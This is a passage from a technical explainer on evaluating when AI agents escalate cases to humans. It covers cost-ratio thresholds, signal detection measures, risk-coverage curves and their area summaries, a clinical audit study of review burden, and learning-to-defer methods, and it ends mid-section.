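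At the threshold, an escalation catches an error with probability 1/R, which is 25% at a ratio of 4 and 2% at a ratio of 50. Overall precision is normally higher, because it includes cases in which the agent was much less sure. Suppose that at a ratio of 4, an agent escalates 100 cases at the threshold and 100 in which it has a 30% chance of being right. It catches about 95 errors in 200 escalations, for a precision of about 48%. To check the threshold, an operator has to look at the escalated cases in which the agent was most confident of being right.

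Below a certain overall precision, an agent would cost less if it never escalated. If H out of E escalations catch an error, they cost E and save H × R, so the savings exceed the cost only when precision, H/E, is above 1/R.

Doctors reason the same way about tests. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That doctor should order a biopsy when the risk is above 10%, and should expect nine out of ten biopsies at a 10% risk to find no such cancer.

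### Scoring three agents by cost

The three agents from the earlier example each worked through 1,000 cases, 200 of which needed a human. If every missed escalation becomes an uncaught error, and one escalation is the unit of cost, then

total cost = escalations + R × missed escalations

| | R = 1 | R = 4 | R = 10 | R = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (200 escalations, 20 missed) | 220 | 280 | 400 | 1,200 |
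| Agent B (200 escalations, 160 missed) | 360 | 840 | 1,800 | 8,200 |
| Agent C (100 escalations, 105 missed) | 205 | 520 | 1,150 | 5,350 |
| Never escalating | 200 | 800 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Always escalating | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At a ratio of 4, agent B does worse than an agent that never escalates, since its precision of 20% is below the limit of 25%. Agent A raises 100 more escalations than C and avoids 85 more misses. C therefore does better than A only when the ratio is below 100 ÷ 85, or about 1.18, where an error is barely worse than a question. Above a ratio of 40, escalating everything works best.

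The operator can compute this score without judging whether the escalated cases needed a human, because each escalation costs the same either way. Someone still has to find the missed escalations, and the cost ratio multiplies any uncertainty about how many there are. Based on the earlier audit of 100 cases, agent A could have missed anywhere from 5 to 68 escalations. At a ratio of 4, its cost is between 220 and 472. At a ratio of 50, its cost is between 450 and 3,600, so the operator can't tell whether A is better than escalating everything.

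Even a perfect agent would cost 200 on this workload, one for each needed escalation. The excess over that minimum is

excess cost = unneeded escalations + (R − 1) × missed escalations

A missed escalation counts R − 1 here because the needed escalation would have carried a penalty of 1. At R = 2, missed and unneeded escalations count equally, so anyone who ranks agents by overall accuracy is assuming that an error is twice as bad as an escalation.

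Published ratios follow several conventions. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* infers that a man who would accept a biopsy at a 20% risk of cancer considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. The same threshold corresponds to R = 5, because R compares an error with any escalation, needed or not. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* subtracts 5 points for a missed escalation and 1 for an unneeded one, and adds 1 for every correct decision. Under this scoring, escalating has the higher expected score when the chance that a case needs a human is above 25%, so the paper's "5:1" is equivalent to R = 4.

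A scorer can also build the threshold into the points for each case. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) does this for factual questions. With a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and declining to answer scores zero. At t = 0.75, that is a gain of 0.25 or a loss of 0.75. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected score for answering is p − t, which is positive exactly when going ahead is the right choice under the cost rule.

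### How models choose when nobody states the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju used the cost rule to study eight models from four families on four datasets of recorded human decisions. The models had to predict whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would judge a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would rate higher. A fifth dataset, of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars, was used as a secondary check.

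Each trial had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a hint about how predictable it was, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. Then it made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju varied the accuracy stated in the hint and plotted how often a model escalated at each level. They fitted a straight line and took the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time as its implicit threshold.

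The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to above 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. Qwen3.5-9B had a threshold of 56% and a larger model in the same family had 81%, while GPT-5-nano had 91%, far above GPT-5-mini. By the cost rule, a threshold of 56% suits errors that are 2.3 times as bad as an escalation, and one of 91% suits errors that are 11 times as bad. None of these thresholds was wrong, because the prompts didn't specify how bad errors or escalations were. But an operator who swaps one model for another may unknowingly change the trade-off between missed and unneeded escalations.

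The researchers removed the hint to find out how accurate the models believed they were. If a model escalated as often as it had with a hint of 85%, they took 85% as its estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). A model's average estimate can be about right even when its estimates for particular types of case are far off. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were 38 points too low on one type of loan case and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment.

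Overconfidence and a low threshold for acting without escalating are separate traits. Mixtral 8x7B rated its accuracy at 97% on average and still preferred to escalate. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy on most types of case but had the lowest threshold of all.

### Telling a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its accuracy is below 75% and go ahead when it is above. They counted decisions that followed this rule as correct.

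| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B hardly responded to the stated costs until it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini improved with either stated costs or more reasoning, perhaps because its baseline already included a little reasoning, which users can't turn off. These percentages count every wrong decision equally. But going ahead at 74% accuracy wastes the equivalent of only 0.04 escalations on average, while going ahead at 50% wastes the equivalent of a whole one, so a model with a higher percentage could still waste more overall.

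Other work has found weaker responses to stated penalties, mostly on exam-style questions that a model may decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) calls frontier models "effectively penalty-blind". In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the penalty for mistakes rose, and scored well below the zero they would have scored by always declining. Earlier studies summarised in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) found that how a prompt offers the option to abstain can matter more than the stakes. One found that models chose better when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected value in separate steps, which fits Qwen's improvement with reasoning.

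A general warning can even make a model miss more escalations. In the healthcare audit, models were told that missed escalations were more harmful than unnecessary ones and were given a checklist of warning signs. Recall rose from 52% to 68% for Qwen3.5-9B but fell from 64% to 52% for Gemma-3-4B, which began asking for clarification in cases it should have handed over.

Fine-tuning worked much better, at least on DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's test. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and escalate if the result was above 1. The trained model scored 100% in eleven of the twelve combinations of dataset and wording, and 98.3% in the other. It scored 100% in every combination that used the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

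The calculation is easy when the accuracy is given, but in real cases it seldom is. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and applied the rule to it correctly. Its score dropped to about 84% on the two datasets they tested. Even that score overstates the model's ability, because the tests covered cost ratios from 2 to 50. At a ratio of 50 the threshold is 98%, so any estimate from 75% to 85% leads to escalation, which is nearly always right. At a ratio of 4, where the estimate matters, the model made the right choice only 48% to 68% of the time. Training had taught it to apply the cost rule but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

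### Poor discrimination and a misplaced threshold

An agent with a high cost may be unable to tell which cases need a human, or it may tell them apart well and escalate too readily or too rarely. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, measures these two faults separately. Let H be recall and F the share of cases not needing a human that the agent escalates anyway. Then

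discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

threshold: c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. A d′ of zero means that the agent does no better than chance. A higher c means that it needs stronger signs of trouble before it escalates.

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 90% | 2.5% | 3.24 | 0.34 |
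| Agent B | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.84 |
| Agent C | 47.5% | 0.6% | 2.43 | 1.28 |

No change of threshold can rescue agent B, which needs a better model or better information about its cases. C mainly needs a lower threshold. The best threshold depends on how common each kind of case is and on the payoffs, as *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out. For C at a cost ratio of 4, the best value of c is about 0.12. If C moved there with the same discrimination, its recall would rise to about 86% and its total cost would fall from 520 to about 354. Its precision would drop from 95% to about 70%, which a team that tracked precision would mistake for a setback. (The calculation assumes that the warning signs follow normal curves of equal width in both kinds of case, which real agents may not satisfy.)

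In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models know when to use a tool, and found both patterns. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 on the same benchmark, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. Across 44 open models, larger models within a family were better at telling when the tool was needed, but size didn't determine how readily they called it. Of two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, one leaned towards calling the tool and the other leaned against it.

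The threshold also proved easier to change. Dong and colleagues moved it by adjusting the models' internal activations, and later by training models to imitate their adjusted versions, without a significant change in discrimination. Accuracy improved in models that had been too reluctant to act and got worse in those that had been too ready. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that system prompts move the threshold for refusing unsafe requests more than they change discrimination. These studies concern tool use and refusals, so a team should check whether the same holds for escalation. If it does, a prompt may be enough to correct an agent like C but is unlikely to improve one like B much.

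A benchmark can also be designed so that agents gain nothing from a bias toward acting or stopping. In AgentAbstain, Liu and colleagues pair a task the agent should carry out with one it should stop on, and give credit only if it handles both correctly. Always acting and always stopping both score zero, and choosing at random can't exceed 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. A low score doesn't show whether an agent acts too often or stops too often, so evaluators should also publish the results for each half.

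### Who sets the cost ratio

A developer can build an agent that follows a cost ratio, but usually doesn't know how badly an error will affect the people who use it. The operator knows what reviewers are paid and how busy they are, and the people harmed by errors know best how serious the harm is. According to the healthcare audit, a hospital must set the costs with the clinical team in charge, and the audit's 5:1 ratio is not an estimate of clinical harm or staffing costs. Vickers and colleagues point out that the costs can differ even between patients, since someone with young children may want every dangerous cancer found, while an older patient may prefer to avoid a biopsy.

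In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) estimated the ratio of error cost to review cost for content moderation, where a model labels posts and videos and people review the doubtful ones. They calculated the cost of a review from the time it took and the reviewer's hourly pay. For the cost of an error, they projected the business lost when customers leave because of undetected mistakes. A review cost about 0.64 times as much as an error, which makes the ratio about 1.6. This counts only the company's losses. It omits the harm to people who see a violent video or have a harmless post removed, unless they are also customers who leave.

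The formula matters as much as the ratio. Bachar and colleagues charge for each error that gets through and also subtract the cost of an error for each one that a reviewer catches, so every catch counts twice. This has the same effect as a cost ratio of about 3.1. For GPT-4o-mini on a set of text posts, they report a cost of $38 with their method and $127 for trusting every label. Their figures imply that roughly 100 of the 148 escalations caught an error. If each catch is counted once at the stated ratio, their method costs about $123, only about $4 less than trusting every label.

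When people disagree about the ratio, an evaluator can report each agent's loss across the range they consider reasonable, alongside the losses from always escalating and never escalating. Vickers and colleagues recommend this for medical tests, under the name decision curve analysis, and would adopt a test if it gives the highest benefit across the reasonable range. In the example, agent A has the lowest loss at every ratio from about 1.18 to 40, so a manager who favours 3 and a safety officer who favours 20 can both accept it without agreeing on a ratio.

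The healthcare audit re-scored its rule-based controller in this way and compared it with prompting alone. At a penalty ratio of 1:1, the controller made results slightly worse for two of the five models, but from 3:1 upwards it improved them for all five. At 20:1, the controller for Qwen3.5-9B scored −0.675 per episode, while escalating every episode would have scored −0.375. By the same arithmetic, escalating everything becomes the better policy for that model once the ratio exceeds 16:1, so a hospital choosing between the two would only have to decide whether a miss is more than 16 times as bad as an unneeded escalation.

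## Risk-coverage curves for deciding which cases go to a human

The cost rule gives an operator one threshold, but it requires a known cost ratio and a calibrated agent. An operator who lacks either can instead try every threshold on finished cases and compare the results. In this setup, which researchers call selective prediction, each of the agent's answers comes with a confidence score. Answers at or above the threshold go out without review, and the rest go to a human. Coverage is the share of cases that the agent handles without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. With a threshold, the agent doesn't choose which cases go to a human, but evaluators can still score each of those cases as an escalation.

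*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu et al., 2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work, which is also the source of the cost rule. El-Yaniv and Wiener formalized selective classification in 2010, and Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) describes El-Yaniv and Wiener's goal as the highest possible accuracy on answered cases, given a fixed limit on abstentions. An operator has the same problem when staff can review only 20% of cases and the agent should handle the other 80% with as few errors as possible.

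The simplest way to get a confidence score is to have the agent state a percentage. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses four other scores. The first is the average log-probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer. The second is the probability that the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much ten additional sampled answers differ in meaning. The fourth comes from a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether the answer is right.

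### Tracing the curve for ten cases

Suppose an agent has finished ten cases and got three of them wrong. The table ranks the cases from most to least confident. Each row shows the result of setting the threshold at that case's confidence, so that the agent keeps that case and every case above it.

| Confidence | Agent's result | Coverage | Errors let through | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
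| 99% | Right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 98% | Right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 96% | Right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 95% | Wrong | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 92% | Right | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 90% | Right | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 85% | Right | 70% | 1 | 14% |
| 80% | Wrong | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 70% | Right | 90% | 2 | 22% |
| 60% | Wrong | 100% | 3 | 30% |

The curve always ends at the agent's overall error rate, here 30%, because at full coverage the agent handles every case without review. Before that point, the risk can fall as well as rise. Lowering the threshold from 96% to 95% adds a confident error, which raises the risk, and the next three answers are right, which lowers it again. An operator who can accept a selective risk of 15% would set the threshold at 85% and have people review three cases.

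The curve depends only on how the agent's confidence ranks the cases. If the agent halved every confidence it stated, the operator would have to halve the thresholds, but the curve would not change. A badly calibrated agent can therefore have an excellent curve. For the same reason, a threshold's numerical value means little until someone has tested it. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the facts that a question depended on, rate their confidence in each, and answer only if the average reached a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 reduced coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%, but raising it to 0.9 reduced coverage to 87.6%.

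### Summing up a curve in one number

The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC:

AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, for c from 0 to 1

where r(c) is the selective risk at coverage c. Lower is better. With ten cases, the area is the average of the ten selective risks, which is 0.153. If confidence had nothing to do with being right, the expected selective risk would be 30% at every coverage and AURC would be 0.30. If the three errors had the three lowest confidences, it would be 0.065.

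AUROC depends only on the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success got higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. The example has seven successes and three failures, which make 21 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 16 of them, so AUROC is 16 ÷ 21, or 0.76. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

AURC depends on an agent's accuracy as well as on how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A second agent that gets only one case in ten wrong but assigns its confidences at random has an expected AURC of 0.10. That is better than the first agent's 0.153, even though the second agent's AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence is useless for choosing what to review. Across the 16 systems that Chatrath and colleagues tested, accuracy had a correlation of −0.80 with AURC but only −0.12 with AUROC. Claude Opus 5's AURC of 0.169 makes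 it look better at judging its own work than Qwen-3.7-Plus, which had 0.219, but Qwen had the better AUROC, at 0.711 to 0.680.

An evaluator can remove most of the effect of accuracy by measuring how far a system gets from random ranking towards perfect ranking. For an overall error rate E, random ranking gives an AURC of E, and the lowest AURC that any ranking can reach is

E + (1 − E) × ln(1 − E)

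Opus 5 had an error rate of 24.3%, so its AURC would be 0.243 with random ranking and 0.032 with perfect ranking. Its actual AURC was 0.169, about 35% of the way from random to perfect. Qwen-3.7-Plus was about 43% of the way from its random-ranking AURC of 0.336 to its perfect-ranking AURC of 0.064.

Another weakness of AURC is that it gives great weight to the few most confident cases. In the ten-case example, an error in the top position raises the selective risk at every coverage and adds 0.29 to AURC, while an error in the last position adds 0.01. Selective risk at low coverage is also estimated from very few cases. Chatrath and colleagues treat their estimates as unstable when a system accepted fewer than 19 cases.

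The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) reduces this problem. It replaces selective risk with the errors let through as a share of all cases, which is c × r. The top position then adds 0.10 and the last position 0.01. For a large set of cases, the area works out as

AUGRC = E × (1 − E) × (1 − AUROC) + E² ÷ 2

Accuracy still affects AUGRC, but the formula shows exactly how much. AUGRC averages c × r, which is easy to interpret because multiplying it by the number of cases gives the number of errors that nobody catches. Şenol reports c × r for single thresholds. With ordinary step-by-step prompting and no option to abstain, the models answered 13.1% of the questions wrong. With the threshold at 0.9, wrong answers fell to 8.9% of all questions.

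All these areas average over coverages that an operator may never use. A team that can review a fifth of its cases needs only the part of the curve above 80% coverage, and a system with a worse overall area may perform better there.

### From the curve to escalation precision and recall

Under the error criterion, by which a case needed a human if the agent would have got it wrong, the curve contains escalation precision and recall at every threshold. Out of N cases, the agent gets E × N wrong. It lets c × r × N of these errors through, so the remaining (E − c × r) × N errors are among the cases that go to a human. The number of escalations is (1 − c) × N. Therefore

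recall = (E − c × r) ÷ E

precision = (E − c × r) ÷ (1 − c)

In the ten-case example, the formulas give these results:

| Coverage | Escalations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 100% | 43% |
| 50% | 5 | 67% | 40% |
| 70% | 3 | 67% | 67% |
| 90% | 1 | 33% | 100% |

Lowering coverage from 70% to 50% adds two reviews but catches no errors, because the agent was right in both cases. Catching the last error, which the agent made with 95% confidence, takes seven reviews.

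Choosing cases to escalate at random leaves the selective risk equal to E, so recall equals the share of cases escalated and precision equals E. Applying the formulas to Şenol's averages at the 0.9 threshold gives a recall of about 32% and a precision of about 34%, compared with 12% and 13% for random choice. These figures are approximate because the models answered under a different prompt when they could abstain. Şenol classes 31% of the abstentions as correct.

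Precision and recall can conceal large differences between methods when most cases need a human. Davidov and colleagues trained a probe to estimate a model's chance of reaching the right answer while it was still reasoning, and stopped the model when the estimate fell too low. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Phi-3 solved only 16% of problems on its own. When it abstained on 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right with the probe and 34% with the baseline methods. Yet recall was 96% with the probe and 92% with the baselines, and precision was 89% and 86%. Since 84% of the problems needed help, any method that abstained on 90% would score well on both. Selective risk, the error rate on the problems the model answered, was 36% with the probe and 66% with the baselines, and is much more useful to a user deciding whether to trust those answers.

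The conversion holds only for the error criterion. On a curve based on correct results, an unauthorised action counts as safely handled whenever its result is right.

### Clinical audits with a human reviewer

Chatrath and colleagues at Scale AI built READY, a procedure that uses the risk-coverage curve to decide how much human review a system needs. They tested it on CliniCARE-Bench, in which an agent searches a patient's records to answer an audit question, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent answers yes, no, or one of two kinds of "indeterminate", and states its confidence as a percentage. An audit succeeds if the answer matches the reference verdict. In the main analysis, 16 systems each audited 750 cases.

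Chatrath and colleagues could replay the same runs at every threshold because the agent finishes each audit before anyone decides whether to review it. They couldn't have done this with questions the agent asks mid-task, because the answer changes what the agent does next.

Nobody reviewed the escalated audits, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of them right. The reliability of the agent and reviewer together is then

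reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × 0.90

where a is the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps, or one minus the selective risk. No threshold could bring the combined reliability above 90%, since the systems were less accurate than the assumed reviewer at every coverage observed. Whether real reviewers do this well is a separate empirical matter.

Chatrath and colleagues randomly split the cases into two halves of 375. On the development half, they looked for the threshold that required the least review while reaching the target reliability plus a margin of five percentage points. They then applied that threshold unchanged to the held-out half. A system qualified only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its reliability reached the target.

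Claude Sonnet 5, with a target of 76%, shows how the bound works. From the published percentages, it kept 264 of the 375 held-out cases and got 221 of them right, an accuracy of 83.7%. Allowing for chance, its true accuracy on such cases could be as low as 79.5%. The lower bound on reliability is therefore

0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.826

which is comfortably above the target. The bound gives no allowance for uncertainty about the reviewers, because their 90% is an assumption. READY's general method also allows for chance variation in how many cases fall below the threshold, but the calculation for these systems treats that share as fixed.

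Over a range of targets, 95% of the thresholds chosen with the margin qualified, compared with only 46% of those chosen without it. A threshold chosen because it just reaches the target on one set of cases has usually reached it partly by luck.

### Equal accuracy with different review burdens

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the development half, scoring 72.5% and 72.8%, a difference of one case out of 375. The recall and precision in the table come from the formulas above.

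| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, development half | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| AURC | 0.203 | 0.222 |
| AUROC | 0.681 | 0.601 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 16.3% | 20.8% |
| Recall at 50% coverage | 70% | 62% |
| Precision at 50% coverage | 39% | 34% |
| Share sent to review, held-out half, 76% target | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Lower bound on reliability, held-out half | 82.6% | 79.7% |

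If people reviewed the half of each system's cases with the lowest confidence, they would see about 73 of Sonnet 5's 103 errors and 63 of GPT-5.4's 102. (The confidence values may not allow a split at exactly half.) To reach the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed a third more review than Sonnet 5. With reviews assigned at random, both systems would have needed review on nearly half of their cases to reach the target plus the margin. Choosing cases by confidence instead reduced the share reviewed by about 19 percentage points for Sonnet 5 and about 9 for GPT-5.4.

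Chatrath and colleagues attribute the gap in review burden to how well the systems rank their own work, since their accuracy was nearly the same, but that was true only on the development half. On the held-out half, the published results for each type of verdict add up to 282 correct cases for Sonnet 5 (75%) and 260 for GPT-5.4 (69%). The held-out difference doesn't explain the gap in review burden, because the thresholds came from the development half, but it does affect what the reviews caught. Sonnet 5's 111 reviews caught 50 of its 93 errors, and GPT-5.4's 147 reviews caught 65 of its 115, so their precision was almost equal, at 45% and 44%. Sonnet 5 still ranked its cases better, since its reviews caught 1.8 times as many errors as the same number of random reviews would have, compared with 1.4 times for GPT-5.4.

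The size of the gap also depends on the target. At a 71% target, the two systems sent 12.0% and 12.5% of cases to review, and GPT-5.4 did not qualify. At 80%, they sent 41.6% and 59.2%. The gap depends even more on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. If reviewers were always right, the gap at the 76% target would nearly disappear, with 25.6% for Sonnet 5 and 27.2% for GPT-5.4. If they were right 80% of the time, it would grow to 41.6% against 68.8%. A weak reviewer improves the results little per escalated case, so the system has to escalate many more cases, including some in which the agent was fairly confident.

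Chatrath and colleagues repeated the analysis, this time counting a run as successful only if the agent also followed an acceptable process. More than a fifth of all runs had a disqualifying process defect. Averaged over systems and targets, the review burden rose from 53% to 70%, and the gap between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 narrowed from about ten points to five. A curve based only on whether verdicts were correct would have overstated how much work many of these systems were ready to do unsupervised.

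Stated confidence may not be the best basis for choosing what to review. Chatrath and colleagues tried a cruder rule that sent every "indeterminate" verdict to a human, along with any yes or no below the confidence threshold. It needed slightly less review on average than using confidence alone, 49% instead of 53%, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time because "indeterminate" is sometimes the right answer. The systems were right in only 49% of their indeterminate verdicts and 76% of the others, so the type of verdict helped predict errors. Confidence also distinguished right from wrong answers within each type, so an operator could use both.

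### Why two systems failed to save reviewers' time safely

At the 76% target, GLM-5.2 appeared to need the least human review of all 16 systems, at 10.9% of cases. Its estimated reliability on the held-out half was 76.2%, but it did not qualify because the lower bound was 72.5%, below the target. The system kept 334 cases and got about 249 right, and an accuracy of 74.6% on that many cases is compatible with a true accuracy of about 70.4%. Even if reviewers had got all 41 of the remaining cases right, the lower bound would have been only 73.6%.

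GLM-5.2 got 75.7% of its cases right in the development half but only 71.5% in the held-out half. A drop of that size between two random halves is not unusual. Chatrath and colleagues calculate that GLM-5.2 would have qualified only with a margin of at least 7.5 points, and its review burden would then have been 32%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had a different problem. Its confidence took only five distinct values on the development half, and a threshold can only separate cases that have different values. If the agent in the ten-case example had given 95% to its top seven cases and 60% to the other three, the operator could review three cases or all ten, but no number in between. No threshold short of full review reached the 76% target plus the margin, so Gemini qualified only by sending every case to a human.

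Gemini was also somewhat unlucky in how the cases were divided between the development and held-out halves. The threshold chosen for the easier 71% target sent 33.6% of held-out cases to review and achieved a reliability of 83.8%, with a lower bound of 80.8%, so it would have easily qualified for the 76% target. Because Gemini had so few distinct confidence values, a small shortfall on the development half raised its review rate to 100%, whereas finer values would have raised it only a little.

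Coarse values can also make a system that ranks cases better send more of them to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy on the development half, 66.4%, and Qwen had the better AURC and AUROC. At the 76% target, however, Qwen sent 61.9% of cases to review and MiniMax sent 33.9%. Qwen sent more because its nearest usable threshold gave a reliability of 87.4%, well above the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over the whole range of targets. But an operator with a single fixed target still has to review the extra cases, even if the system ranks them well.

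### Agents that give only one point on the curve

Most agents that decide for themselves when to ask a human don't provide a score for each case. They escalate some cases and handle the others, which gives one coverage and one selective risk. With no threshold to vary, an evaluator has only this one point on the risk-coverage curve and can't calculate AURC or AUROC.

Comparing two such points directly can be misleading. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones. This doesn't show which is better at knowing when to abstain, since the second might also be 99% accurate on its most confident 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore set the threshold of one system to match the coverage of the model that makes its own decisions,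 then compare their selective risks.

This requires a confidence score from at least one of the systems. When neither has one, an evaluator can still make a rough comparison by dropping or adding escalations at random. Agents A and C from the earlier example had coverages of 80% and 90%. If an operator ignored a random half of A's 200 escalations, A would reach C's coverage with about 110 missed escalations, compared with C's 105. C is therefore barely better at choosing the most important cases than a random selection from A's escalations. In the other direction, adding 100 random escalations to C's would lower its coverage to 80% and leave about 93 missed escalations, compared with A's 20. Random choice is a fairly low standard, so the comparison is most informative when a system fails to beat it clearly.

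Like agent B in the earlier example, a real model can escalate about the right number of cases and still choose badly. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, counting a problem as solvable if the model got at least one of five attempts right. But only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, fewer than if it had always chosen to solve. These figures imply that it delegated about 41% of the problems it needed to delegate, with a precision of about 42%. Another training method raised the share of correct decisions to 87.8%.

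### What matched coverage reveals about training to abstain

Zhang and colleagues used matched coverage to study what models learn when trained to abstain. They tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. One training method, TruthRL, gives the model +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one, and a reward in between for abstaining. With that reward set to zero, the trained models had an average selective risk of 26.9%. The original models had 31.3% at the same coverage when semantic entropy was used to choose which answers to withhold. TruthRL seemed to have taught the models to choose better which questions to abstain on.

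To check this, Zhang and colleagues split the selective risk into separate contributions:

r = E ÷ c − G − ((1 − c) ÷ c) × D

E is the original model's error rate. G is the net number of answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. D is the share of abstentions on which the original model would have been wrong. If training doesn't change the answers, G is zero, and solving for D gives the formula for escalation precision above.

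TruthRL and semantic entropy had almost the same average D, 84.3% and 84.6%, while the simpler log-probability score reached only 59.5%. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from G, since training made the models better at answering questions. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models only to answer correctly and used a probe to decide which answers to withhold, the average selective risk was 26.0%, slightly lower than TruthRL's. Across three settings of the abstention reward, this simpler approach had the lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons.

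The experiments used short factual questions, so they don't show that the same is true of agents on long tasks. But a developer who trains an agent to escalate, and then finds fewer errors in its unsupervised work, could easily conclude that the agent has become better at choosing what to escalate when it may only have become better at the work. To tell these apart, the developer needs to know how often the agent would have been wrong before and after training, including on the cases it escalated.

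Changing the reward for abstaining did not turn the single point into a useful risk-coverage curve. Zhang and colleagues trained separate models with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than five percentage points. In a preliminary test with a reward of −1, the same as for a wrong answer, a model answered almost everything. At −0.9 coverage dropped sharply, and higher rewards made little further difference. An operator who wanted coverage halfway between these two levels would have had no obvious way to train for it.

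Adding a confidence threshold to such a model gives the operator only partial control. The threshold can withhold more of the model's answers, which lowers coverage, but it can't restore answers the model never produced. An operator can therefore make a self-escalating agent more cautious by checking the work it didn't escalate. To find out whether the agent escalates too much, the operator also needs its best attempts at the escalated cases and a confidence score for each.

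## Learning to defer: counting how well the human does

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers had a 90% chance of getting any escalated audit right, and many of the other measures treat the human as always right. But people are better at some cases than others, and escalating to someone who will get the case wrong gains nothing. Learning to defer means training a system to send each case to the model or the human, whichever is expected to do better.

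### The joint loss and the rule that minimizes it

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer. The model is often wrong about melanomas that lack pigment, so a rule based on its confidence would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should decide even though its confidence is low.

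Training a model means adjusting it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it does. Learning to defer uses the loss of the model and the human together:

joint loss = model's loss on the cases it keeps + human's loss on the cases it defers

An older method, rejection learning, replaces the human's loss with a fixed penalty for each case passed to the human. Madras and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to learning to defer if the human's loss is the same on every case, as it would be for a human who never errs.

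Madras and colleagues tested this on records of criminal defendants, predicting who would reoffend. A second model with extra information stood in for the human. In one experiment, they flipped the simulated human's decisions on younger defendants 30% of the time, which made it less accurate overall than the first model. The system that learned to defer sent the simulated human fewer of the younger defendants. This system was more accurate than rejection learning at every deferral rate, and at its best it beat both the first model and the simulated human working alone.

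Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count plain errors:

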